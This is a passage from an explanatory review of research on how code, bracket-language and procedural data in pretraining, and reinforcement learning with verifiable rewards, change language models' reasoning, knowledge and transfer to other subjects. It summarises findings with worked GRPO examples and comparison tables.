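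Petty and colleagues found that code hardly changed the share of answers with balanced brackets, so learning to close brackets is unlikely to explain the gains on logical notation. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) argues, by contrast, that training heavily on code makes small models produce well-formed output by default, because brackets, quotation marks and colons are very common in code and rare in prose. The two findings are compatible because Petty and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on thousands of correctly formatted answers. After that, even models pretrained without code balanced their brackets nearly every time on most of the tests. A small model without such fine-tuning has more to gain from having seen code.

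### How much code, and when

Aryabumi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere trained 64 models, each with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. They report relative changes, so a gain of 8% on a score of 50 is 4 points. Their reasoning score combines 11 tests of skills such as answering questions and completing sentences, and their world-knowledge score comes from two sets of factual questions.

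In one experiment, six small models were each trained on 200 billion tokens, with code replacing between 0% and 100% of the text. Reasoning was best at 25% code, 3.4% above the text-only model, but world knowledge was already 3.4% lower. At 75% code, reasoning held up but world knowledge fell by 31%. With only code, reasoning fell by 18% and world knowledge by 86%. These results are consistent with Petty and colleagues' view that code can improve some skills while the model learns fewer facts.

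The order of training made a large difference. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then 200 billion tokens of mostly text scored 8.8% higher on reasoning than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text. A model trained on an even mixture of code and text throughout scored only 3.2% higher. When a stage of mostly text followed the even mixture, the model scored 8.2% higher than the text-only model on reasoning and about 4% higher on world knowledge. Finishing on text therefore seems to avoid the loss of factual knowledge, at least at this scale.

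The gain in reasoning looks large compared with the effect of model size. Making a model about six times bigger raised its reasoning score by only 5% to 9%, but nearly tripled its world knowledge score. These reasoning tests may respond weakly to any improvement in models this small.

Ma, Petty, Aryabumi and their colleagues did not vary the share of mathematical text, so their experiments provide little evidence about its effect. Results for code may not carry over to mathematics, since a textbook proof is mostly English sentences. Some indirect evidence comes from Aryabumi and colleagues, who finished some training runs with 40 billion tokens of higher-quality material. Reasoning performance did not improve when this material contained text, mathematics and instructions but no code, but it improved by 3.6% when 20% of the material was code. The researchers never tested mathematics separately,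 so this does not show that it is useless.

### Brackets without meaning

Code is full of English comments and meaningful names, and a program that calculates tax contains facts about tax. An improvement from pretraining on code therefore cannot show that the form of code alone helps. Strings of brackets are a cleaner test because they contain no facts.

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained models on several artificial languages before any English. Two of these consist of brackets of k different kinds:

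```text
k-Dyck:          ( [ { } ] )
k-Shuffle Dyck:  ( [ { ] ) }
```

In k-Dyck, the most recently opened bracket must close first. English has similar nesting in "the key that the guests lost was brass", where "guests" and "lost" sit between "key" and "was". In k-Shuffle Dyck, every bracket must still close, but the pairs may cross. English pairs can cross too, as in "Ann and Bob ordered soup and salad respectively", where Ann goes with soup and Bob with salad.

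The shuffled language looks messier than k-Dyck but is easier to check. A program needs only one counter for each kind of bracket, to confirm that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the counts are equal at the end. Checking k-Dyck also requires matching each closing bracket with the right opening one. Hu and colleagues expected the most helpful languages to have a hierarchical structure, as English does, and a rule that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, could learn reliably enough to apply to longer strings.

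They trained models with 160 million parameters on 30 million to 260 million tokens of formal language, and then on about 665 million tokens of web text. For comparison, they started other models on ordinary text, random numbers or a language in which each string is a sequence written twice, such as 123123. The next table gives the results for each formal language at the best length of early training they found. The grammar test compares the probabilities a model gives to two sentences, such as "Diane watched Alan" and "Diane screamed Alan".

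| Material before the main training | Loss on web text (lower is better) | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.780 | 71.0% |
| Ordinary text | 3.754 | 71.0% |
| k-Dyck | 3.743 | 71.9% |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | 3.741 | 71.8% |
| Sequences written twice | 3.792 | 71.4% |
| Random numbers | 3.798 | 71.2% |

Surprisingly, meaningless brackets helped slightly more than the same amount of English, but the advantage is small. A difference of 0.013 in loss means the model gave the correct next token about 1.3% more probability on average, and the uncertainty Hu and colleagues report for each loss is around 0.015. The gain on the grammar test is also close to its margin of error.

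Ordinary text produced about two-thirds of the improvement in loss (0.026 out of 0.039), which is odd because the model went on to read the same kind of text anyway. The training schedule may be part of the reason. At the start of each stage, the researchers gradually raised the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, from a low value. A model with an early stage therefore went through this warm-up twice. But the schedule can't be the whole explanation, since training on random numbers with the same schedule made the model worse.

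Training on the bracket language k-Shuffle Dyck worked best at about 30 million tokens, the smallest amount tested, and k-Dyck, another bracket language, worked best at about twice that. Training on more of either language made the model worse at predicting English.

The benefit persisted in a larger model. A one-billion-parameter model that began with k-Shuffle Dyck needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the loss that a model trained only on text reached after 1.63 billion, a reduction of 33%.

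### Sorting, copying and removing duplicates

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, tried a wider range of meaningless data. Simple programs generated all of it, and in most cases the model had to predict the result of an operation:

| Operation | Input | Result to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Sort | 3 1 2 | 1 2 3 |
| Reverse | 1 2 3 | 3 2 1 |
| Set (remove duplicates) | 1 2 2 | 1 2 |
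| Union (combine without duplicates) | 1 2 and 2 3 | 1 2 3 |
| Delete | 1 2 3, remove 2 | 1 3 |
| Stack (remove the newest item, then list from the top) | 1 2 3, remove one | 2 1 |

They also used bracket languages and a cellular automaton, a row of zeros and ones that changes at each step according to a fixed rule.

The first experiments used tiny models and found that each kind of data helped with particular skills. In one test, the model is given 30 pairs of symbols and must recall the partner of one symbol. Early training on k-Dyck with four kinds of bracket raised accuracy from 11% to 98%. Early training on Union raised accuracy on multiplication from 43% to 64% but lowered it on sorting from 83% to 17%. A model can therefore learn a procedure that interferes with another task.

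The researchers next trained models of roughly 124 million parameters, first on a small amount of Set, Sort or Union data and then on web text, code or mathematics questions. After 2.1 million tokens of the early data, a model reached the usual loss with 55% of the web text or 67% of the code it would otherwise need. For mathematics, 10.4 million tokens reduced the amount needed to 86%. Some of these gains carried over to other tests. One small model trained on code solved a few programming problems, while the same model without the early stage solved none in up to 80 attempts.

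The benefit was somewhat smaller for models with 1.3 billion parameters, which needed 34% less web text and 25% less code, compared with 45% and 33% less for the smaller models. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers did not report a reduction for mathematics at the larger size.

### Why meaningless data might help

People often suggest that code helps because it is cleaner than web text, as programmers test it and software flags many of their mistakes. Aryabumi and colleagues found some support for this when they replaced 10% of the code from the web with formally verified Python problems. The reasoning score of a model trained only on code rose by 9%. But the new problems may also have been more varied or better explained, which could account for the gain. The artificial languages show more clearly that an absence of errors is not enough. Training on the language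 that repeats each sequence made models slightly worse at English, even though every string in it is correct.

Hu and colleagues favour an explanation based on nested structure. They trained a model on k-Shuffle Dyck and identified the half of its attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. Attention heads let a model use information from earlier in the text. They then trained the whole model on English and switched off half its heads. The model did much better when it kept the heads it had used for brackets than when it kept a random half, so it was still using those heads for English.

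Training on imitation strings that preserved how often single brackets, pairs and triples appeared, but did not follow the rule of the language, helped less than training on the real strings. So the model trained on real strings had learned something from the rule itself as well as from the frequency of the symbols.

Nesting can't be the full explanation, because Set, Sort and Union involve no nesting and also help with English. Jiang and colleagues think that models learn procedures, such as looking back for a matching symbol or checking whether one has already appeared. These would be useful for ordinary text, which constantly refers back to people and things already mentioned. One of Hu and colleagues' results fits this idea well. They gave models a passage that contains the same list of words twice and measured how well the models predicted the second list. The loss was 3.393 without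 early training, 3.354 after ordinary text and 3.297 after k-Shuffle Dyck. These differences are much larger than the margins of error.

Jiang and colleagues also ruled out some simpler explanations. Early training tends to make attention heads focus on fewer symbols, but forcing this focus on an untrained model did not produce the same benefit. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement, removed most of the benefit, so early training does more than give the weights a convenient range of sizes.

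It is less clear where in the network the useful procedures are. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a part called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes the information at each position separately. After the early training, Jiang and colleagues kept only the attention weights or only the MLP weights and reset the rest to random values. Keeping the attention weights worked best for code without comments, while keeping the MLP weights worked best for English, cutting the web text needed to 42%, compared with 55% when they kept everything. Keeping both worked best for commented code and mathematics questions, which mix ordinary language with formal structure.

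The result for English is puzzling because researchers believe that MLPs store much of a model's factual knowledge, and sorting numbers provides no facts. It also complicates the explanation based on nesting, because Hu and colleagues switched off only attention heads and so did not measure how much the MLPs contributed. Jiang and colleagues say that a full explanation is still missing.

### What the tests measured

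The experiments with brackets and procedures mostly measured how well models predict text. This is different from truthfulness, because a model also lowers its loss by predicting the popular falsehoods in its training text.

Jiang and colleagues tested common sense and found small gains. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most plausible of four endings to a passage, the score rose from 27.6% to 28.3%, while guessing would give 25%. Scores this close to chance are weak evidence about whether early formal training improves judgement.

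Aryabumi and colleagues' factual questions come closer to measuring reliability. They show how often a model answers correctly, but not whether it responds "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. The researchers also had another model compare answers to 200 open-ended requests. The models trained with code beat the text-only model by 6.6 percentage points, but the answers the judging model preferred were not necessarily correct. None of these studies reported separate results for moral judgement or honesty.

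All the models with code or formal data in their pretraining were also small, with at most 2.8 billion parameters, and had little training by commercial standards. Hu and colleagues' largest model was trained on 1.6 billion tokens, while Meta's first LLaMA, released in 2023, was trained on 1.4 trillion, more than 800 times as many. An early advantage might shrink over a run that long, because the model has many more chances to learn the same procedures from ordinary text. Petty and colleagues note that they did not examine how code in pretraining interacts with later training on instructions and human preferences, which shapes much of how a finished chatbot behaves.

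## How training on checkable answers works and what it changes

Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) adjusts the model based on whether a checker marks its answers correct. Models trained this way get many more checkable answers right. Researchers disagree about how far the improvement carries over to other tasks, and about whether the training adds new ability or makes existing ability more reliable.

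### One training step

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the quantity that RLVR tries to maximise as

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

θ is the model's weights, x is a training problem and y is an answer the model gives. The reward r is 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. E means the average over problems and answers, so J is the model's average chance of passing on a single attempt.

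A popular method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model answer each problem several times and compares the answers with one another. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula for the score of each answer, called its advantage:

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

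Suppose a model makes eight attempts to count the divisors of 360, and two of them reach the correct answer, 24. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. This is 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, for each attempt that reaches 24, and −0.25/0.433, or −0.58, for each of the others. Training then raises the probability of the two correct answers and lowers the probability of the other six, in proportion to their advantages.

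| Accepted answers out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none accepted | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none rejected |

Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare success, but when every answer in a group fails, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens when every answer passes. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, all eight answers will fail about 92% of the time. Cai and colleagues point out that the model therefore learns least from problems just beyond its reach. It may still get better at them through what it learns from easier problems.

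GRPO also limits how much a single step can change the model. If the limit is 20% and a token in an accepted answer starts with a probability of 10%, the step stops pushing that probability up once it reaches 12%. This keeps a few lucky answers from changing the model too much at once.

The checker marks only the final answer, so training credits every token in both accepted answers equally, even if one of them reached 24 by a faulty method. Training can still favour good reasoning indirectly, because a sound method gets the right answer on many more problems than one that succeeded by luck.

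It is hard to say how often bad reasoning survives. Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* that during reinforcement learning, answers became more accurate while the reasoning was correct less often. This is weak evidence, because they show the result only in a graph and counted reasoning as incorrect if it skipped a step. Their models also wrote shorter reasoning late in training, so some of the decline may come from skipped steps rather than wrong ones.

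### The same problems, two kinds of training

Huan and colleagues compared reinforcement learning (RL) with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They further trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model with 14 billion parameters, on the same set of about 47,000 maths problems and nothing else. The SFT copy learned to imitate a larger model's solutions, including its long reasoning, while the RL copy practised with 16 attempts at each problem.

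The table shows the percentage scores before and after training.

| Test | Subject | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition maths | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition maths | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | Varied maths problems | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad maths | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
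| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | Exams for health professionals | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | Conversation about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | Spotting made-up content | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

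Both methods greatly improved competition maths scores. On the last four tests, which Huan and colleagues call non-reasoning tasks, the average fell from 45.7 to 21.1 after SFT but rose to 53.2 after RL. On the four other reasoning tests, from GPQA-Diamond to HeadQA, the researchers report an average of 60.0 for the RL model, but its individual scores average 51.0. That is still higher than the SFT model's 45.3.

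Some of the SFT model's lowest scores are probably due to the format of its answers. Deciding whether a text contains made-up content is close to a yes-or-no task, so even guessing should score far above 2.3%. The model may have written long deliberations when the marking program was designed for short replies. That would still be a serious fault in a product, but it would not mean that training had erased the model's knowledge.

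The same caution applies to some of the improvements. The base model scored 10.7% on multiple-choice planning questions, worse than guessing would normally give, so much of the jump to 65.4% may come from learning to answer in the expected form.

### What the Transferability Index measures

To summarise these results, Huan and colleagues define a Transferability Index. For each test they calculate the relative gain, (new score − old score)/old score, and average the gains within each group of tests. The index is

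TI = 100 × (average relative gain on the other group) / (average relative gain on maths)

An index of +50 means the model's relative gain outside maths was half its gain on maths, and a negative index means the model got worse outside maths.

On the non-reasoning tasks, the RL model's relative gains were 182% on CoQA, 9.3% on MC-TACO, 1.2% on IFEval and 14.0% on HaluEval, an average of 51.6%. Its average gain on the four maths tests was 175.9%. Huan and colleagues report an index of +29.3, which is the first average as a percentage of the second.

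CoQA accounts for 88% of the +29.3 result. The base model scored only 10.0 on CoQA, so a rise of 18.2 points counts as a 182% gain, while a similar rise on MC-TACO would have counted as 27%. Without CoQA, the index would be +4.6. In this experiment, RL on maths therefore left general abilities intact and perhaps improved them slightly, but the scores don't support a benefit as broad as +29.3 suggests.

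The planning test has a similar effect on the index for other reasoning. The printed values are +79.6 for RL and +68.6 for SFT, but the scores in the table give +83.9 and +85.7, so SFT is slightly ahead. Without the planning test, the values are +15.0 for RL and −0.5 for SFT. RL does better on the remaining three tests, but its gain there is much smaller than its gain on maths.

Huan and colleagues also calculated the index for models released by other developers. All nine SFT models in their main comparison got worse at non-reasoning tasks, while four of the five RL models improved. The exception was DAPO-Qwen-32B, with an index of −6.8. These models differ in size and training data as well as training method, but the pattern is consistent with the controlled experiment.

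### Why RL might do less damage

An SFT model learns from text that another model wrote, including some that it would have been very unlikely to write itself. An RL model learns from its own answers, which researchers call *on-policy* training. In the 2026 ICML version of their paper, Huan and colleagues identify on-policy training as the main cause of better transfer, whether the training uses RL or supervised learning. This matters for the wider claim about mathematics because it means that some of the benefit comes from training a model on its own answers, which would not require a checker.

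Their evidence includes measurements of how much each model changed. They first examined hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces as it processes text. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these numbers vary most, then measured how far the average position along two such directions moved during training. On maths, the average movement was 8.5 for RL and 19.2 for SFT on long reasoning.

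They also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the next token. KL divergence measures this difference and equals 0 when two models give identical probabilities. On instruction-following requests, the RL model's divergence from the base model was 0.019, compared with 0.283 for a second SFT model, trained on solutions without long reasoning. In one example, the researchers asked for a resignation email. Only 14 tokens in the RL model's reply had a different rank among the base model's predictions, including words such as "formally". In the reply of the model fine-tuned on long reasoning, 158 tokens did, including many uses of "Wait", an odd word to repeat for this task.

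The measurements of hidden states fit the explanation less well for non-reasoning tasks. The hidden states moved almost as much with RL (36.9) as with SFT on long reasoning (38.2), but the RL model's average score was 53.2 and the SFT model's was 21.1, so this drift can't explain most of the gap. The original experiment also used a learning rate 50 times higher for SFT than for RL. This might have caused some of the damage, though SFT often uses higher learning rates in practice.

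### Five ways to train on mathematics

Zhou and colleagues compared a wider range of methods. For each, they checked whether a model with extra mathematical training beat a similar model without it on tests of logic, science, common sense and code.

| Training | Models | General reasoning tests on which the score rose |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on mathematical text | DeepSeekMath | 6 of 8 |
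| More pretraining, on mathematical text | Rho-Math | 4 of 8 |
| SFT on maths, science and engineering questions | MAmmoTH2 | 4 of 8 |
| SFT on maths with short solutions | Two models based on Mistral-7B | 2 of 8 each |
| SFT on maths with long, self-checking solutions | LIMO | 6 of 6 |
| SFT on mostly maths, with long, self-checking solutions | s1.1 | 5 of 6 |
| RL on maths | Four models | 3 or 4 of 4 |

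Each row shows whether a method helped its own starting model. The rows can't be ranked fairly against each other, because the methods started from different base models and the researchers used harder tests for the stronger ones. Training on short maths solutions helped little, and six of the eight scores fell for both models trained on them. Long solutions helped much more. With LIMO, which trained on 817 examples, scores rose from 26.4% to 44.5% on logic-grid puzzles and from 65.4% to 73.1% on a test of logical reading.

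How the solutions were written mattered more than the subject of the examples. Zhou and colleagues had another model shorten the solutions used to train s1.1 to about 419 tokens each, then trained a new model on the same questions with the shortened solutions. The new model scored lower than the starting model on five of the six general tests. The long solutions seem to have taught models to check intermediate steps and try another approach, which is useful well beyond maths. On the logical reading test, LIMO's answers averaged 2,303 tokens, up from 414 for the starting model, so the extra accuracy requires more computation and makes users wait longer.

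Zhou and colleagues tested only reasoning, while Huan and colleagues, who found damage from SFT, also tested non-reasoning tasks. Their results therefore don't necessarily conflict. Huan and colleagues gave LIMO an index of +16.8 for other reasoning tasks and −6.7 for non-reasoning tasks, so training on long solutions can improve a model's reasoning while making it slightly worse at simpler requests.

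RL also raised most scores, but the starting models were base models or maths models that had not learned to answer ordinary requests. RL raised the score of one model based on Qwen2.5-32B from 79.7% to 92.2% on a science exam for schoolchildren. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had ordinary instruction training and no extra maths stage, scored 93.3% on the same exam. Some of the apparent gain from RL on maths may therefore come from learning to answer questions properly, which developers can teach in other ways.

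### New ability or better use of old ability

The tests so far mostly measure how often a model succeeds in one attempt. Yue and colleagues asked whether RLVR also lets a model solve problems that its base model could not solve at all. They gave both models many attempts at each problem and compared their pass@k scores.

If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 2%, that chance rises from 2% for one attempt to 99.4% for 256. A model can therefore score well on pass@256 even if it rarely produces correct solutions.

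Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After RLVR, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%, but given 256 attempts at each problem, it solves only the first, while the base model would almost always solve both. Researchers call this *sharpening*, because training makes the model's likelier answers even more likely.

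Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The RLVR models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that RLVR made models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but often reduced the range of problems they could solve.

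As further evidence, they showed that the base model gave high probability to the solutions its RLVR version wrote, though they checked only two problems. They also tested a model trained by *distillation*, or imitating a stronger model's solutions. The distilled model beat its base model however many attempts each was given, as one would expect if the stronger model had supplied methods the base model lacked.

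Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have about a 23% chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes a stricter score, CoT-Pass@K, which requires correct reasoning as well as a correct answer. In its comparison of a 32-billion-parameter base model with a version trained with RLVR, the base model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning, while the RLVR model's reasoning was consistently rigorous.

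Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and checked some solutions by hand. They found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 school-level problems that the base model rarely solved. The result for AIME was five out of six, leaving out one unclear case. These samples are small, but they show that luck can't explain all of the base models' success. Another language model judged the reasoning for the stricter score and may have missed some errors.

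*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) agrees that pass@256 often falls, but attributes this to training for too long. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of solving it within 256 is almost 100%. More training on that problem can barely improve its pass@256, but can make the model's answers less varied and so reduce its chances on other problems. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, one model's average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

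Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary RLVR. Even more problems eventually went from solved to unsolved, which hid the gain in the overall score. Some of this movement may be chance, because a model that solves a problem 0.3% of the time will fail all 256 attempts nearly half the time. Their stronger evidence is that training the model only on problems it had failed eight times out of eight raised its pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO provides no training signal when all eight attempts fail, but a fixed penalty for each failure can still steer the model away from approaches that don't work.

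*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that RL after SFT on the same questions only made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve, while RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint also raised pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. One possible reason is that the model had already seen correct solutions during SFT, so it had fewer left to find through RL.

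Cai and colleagues got a larger gain by adding a little help from a stronger model. In each of three rounds, they picked 10 problems that the model being trained solved only after many attempts and 10 that it had not solved in 256 attempts. It learned from the stronger model's solutions to these 20 problems and then continued with GRPO. Average pass@256 across five starting models rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The stronger model probably supplied some of the new methods, so this result fits Yue and colleagues' view of distillation and does not show what a checker could do alone.

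### Combining known skills

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A model may be able to add and multiply but unable to plan a calculation that uses both several times. If it learns to plan such calculations, it can solve problems it could not solve before, even though it has learned no new operation.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied this with a game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can combine 3, 5 and 7 to make 22, as 3 × 5 + 7. After RL, models succeeded with more numbers than they had trained on and with arrangements of operations they had not seen. They still struggled with some arrangements, particularly those with most of the operations on the right-hand side of the expression.

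*Composition-RL* (2026) tests the idea on larger models by joining maths problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. Models trained on pairs also improved on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 40.3% after RL on the original separate problems. A model with 30 billion parameters reached 78.4%, compared with 58.5%.

*OMEGA* (2025) found that RL produced strong results on individual mathematical skills, often above 69%, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that combined two of them. Accuracy usually stayed near zero on problems that needed a different strategy from the one the model had practised. *Composition-RL* may have found better results because its models trained on combined problems, while those in *OMEGA* trained on the skills separately.

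### The question in 2026

Recent work has narrowed the dispute but not settled it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) takes a position similar to that of Yue and colleagues, arguing that RLVR without outside help mainly changes how often a model gives answers it could already produce. The experiments by Chen and colleagues and in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* suggest that this is more true of the usual training recipe than of reinforcement learning in general.

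The same result can support both the view that RLVR sharpens existing ability and the view that it adds new ability. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of RLVR on school arithmetic. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They interpret this as sharpening, although other researchers treat a rise in pass@256 as a sign of new ability. The rise in pass@256 amounts to only about three problems, because they measured it on 128.

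Bangera and Gupta rely mainly on evidence from inside the model. They inserted mistakes into its arithmetic and trained simple classifiers to detect them from its hidden states. The classifiers did about equally well at every training stage they examined, so the model had not come to represent these mistakes more clearly. But the earliest stage already included 200 steps of RLVR, so they may have missed earlier changes. A model could also get better at choosing a method without getting better at representing arithmetic mistakes.

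All these comparisons used models with at most 32 billion parameters, while commercial developers train much larger models for longer. The proofs that OpenAI's models produced in 2026 don't settle the question either, because a finished proof doesn't show which training stage its ideas came from.

Sharpening alone is an improvement for someone who asks a question once. A base model that could find the right answer within 256 attempts is of little use to a person who has no checker to identify it.

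## Transfer from mathematics and code to other kinds of judgement

Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on maths need not damage a model's other abilities. But someone who wants help with a contract or an investment needs the training to make the model better at law or finance. Several research teams have tested for such gains with professional questions, logic puzzles, problems about cause and effect, and forecasts of real events.

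### Law, medicine and finance

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) compared 18 openly available models trained with reinforcement learning with the models they were built from. Most were trained on maths or code, but two were trained on finance, one on chat and one on following instructions. Across the 16 tests, average accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points on the kinds of task a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points on other kinds.

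The changes varied widely around the averages, from −26 to +30 points on familiar tasks and from −28 to +24 on unfamiliar ones. The medians are +1.7 and −2.5 respectively, so the pattern does not depend on a few extreme cases. But some of the starting models barely answered at all. One solved 0.5% of a set of simple Python problems before reinforcement learning and 76.8% afterwards, probably because it had learned to give its answers in the expected form.

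Models trained on maths, code or both gained 11.1 points on maths and 5.8 on code, but lost 0.3 on five tests covering medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables. Models trained on other material gained 21.4 points on maths and 12.2 on code, which suggests that transfer works better towards maths and code than away from them. This second result is fragile because much of it seems to come from one model trained to follow instructions, whose score on the AIME maths competition rose from 2.9% to 56.2%. Both finance models got worse on three of the four maths tests.

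Comparing models from different developers can't isolate the effect of the training subject, so Hu, Zhu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same method, each on 40,000 problems. One copy practised maths, another code, and the third a mix of many other subjects, excluding questions that only tested recall. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on ten of the tests.

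| Test | Subject | Before | After maths | After code | After other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School maths | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition maths | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| MBPP | Simple Python problems | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| BigCodeBench | Harder programming tasks | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
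| LegalBench | Law | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench | Finance | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |
| MedQA | Medical exams | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| PubMedQA | Medical research | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| TabFact | Checking claims against tables | 66.8 | 67.8 | 66.4 | 65.8 |

Maths training helped with most of the programming tests. Code training helped less with maths, raising the AIME score by 1.7 points but lowering the GSM8K score by 4.7. Neither changed the law score by as much as a point, and both lowered the finance score. Training on other subjects slightly raised all four maths scores but did not clearly help with programming. It also produced the lowest finance score, so practice on one set of professional or academic questions does not necessarily help with another.

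These results are better evidence of no dependable benefit than of general harm. The maths model lost 1.8 points outside maths in Hu, Zhu and colleagues' average, which weights each test by its number of questions. If the 12 tests outside maths count equally, it gained about 0.5 points. Only its finance and MedQA scores fell by more than a fraction of a point.

The MedQA loss may not be real. In another maths run, after the same single pass through the data, the model scored 30.8%, higher than the starting model. The finance loss, however, appeared in every run that used this starting model.

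The researchers repeated the maths training with a different model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. This time accuracy outside maths rose by 1.4 points, and the MedQA score rose from 20.1% to 53.5%. Maths problems don't cover medicine, so the model probably already contained the information for many of the answers but had failed to give them properly.

The models' size also limits what the experiment can show. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that gets about a quarter of medical exam questions right has little medical knowledge to reason with. A large commercial model has far more and might gain more from better reasoning. Hu, Zhu and colleagues found no sign that gains transferred better in larger models, but they compared only a few model families, and no model had more than 32 billion parameters.

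### Six subjects compared

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) divided reasoning more finely in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They built Guru, a collection of about 92,000 checkable problems in maths, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. Simulation here means working out what a program will output, or what input it received, without running it. For each subject, they trained a separate copy of two Qwen2.5 base models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on 3,000 problems. They trained another copy of each model on the combined 18,000 problems.

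Training on maths, code or science improved results in all three. Results in logic, simulation and tables improved mainly when the model was trained on those subjects. In *What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the university where several of the researchers work, Cheng said that after training on maths "we don't see reasoning improvements on logic". The copy trained on all six subjects did about as well in each as the copy trained only on that subject, and sometimes better.

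A comparison with models from other teams shows how specialised the skills can be. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model trained mainly on maths, scored 47.5% on AIME, against 34.9% for a model of the same size trained on the full Guru collection. On zebra puzzles, where the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house and owns which pet, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 0.5% and the Guru model 45.2%. The Guru model had practised zebra puzzles, so its higher score reflects practice rather than a better general ability to reason. But the model trained mainly on maths sometimes does better outside maths too. The 7-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero beat its Guru counterpart by 69.4% to 61.7% at inferring a program's input, which is a simulation task.

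The difficulty of the training problems mattered too. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on mostly hard maths problems instead of a mixture of difficulties, its AIME score rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, the test of short programs, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. Training on harder maths problems may therefore improve a model's competition results while making it worse at simple tasks in other subjects.

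Cheng and colleagues suggest that maths, code and science benefit from one another because base models have already seen a lot of all three in pretraining. In their view, reinforcement learning on any of these subjects brings out skills the model already has, while logic puzzles require it to learn new ones. This is plausible, but their experiments did not vary the pretraining data. Difficulty may explain part of the pattern, since even within maths and code, training on other subjects raised scores on the easier tests much more than on AIME and competitive programming.

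### Training on logic puzzles

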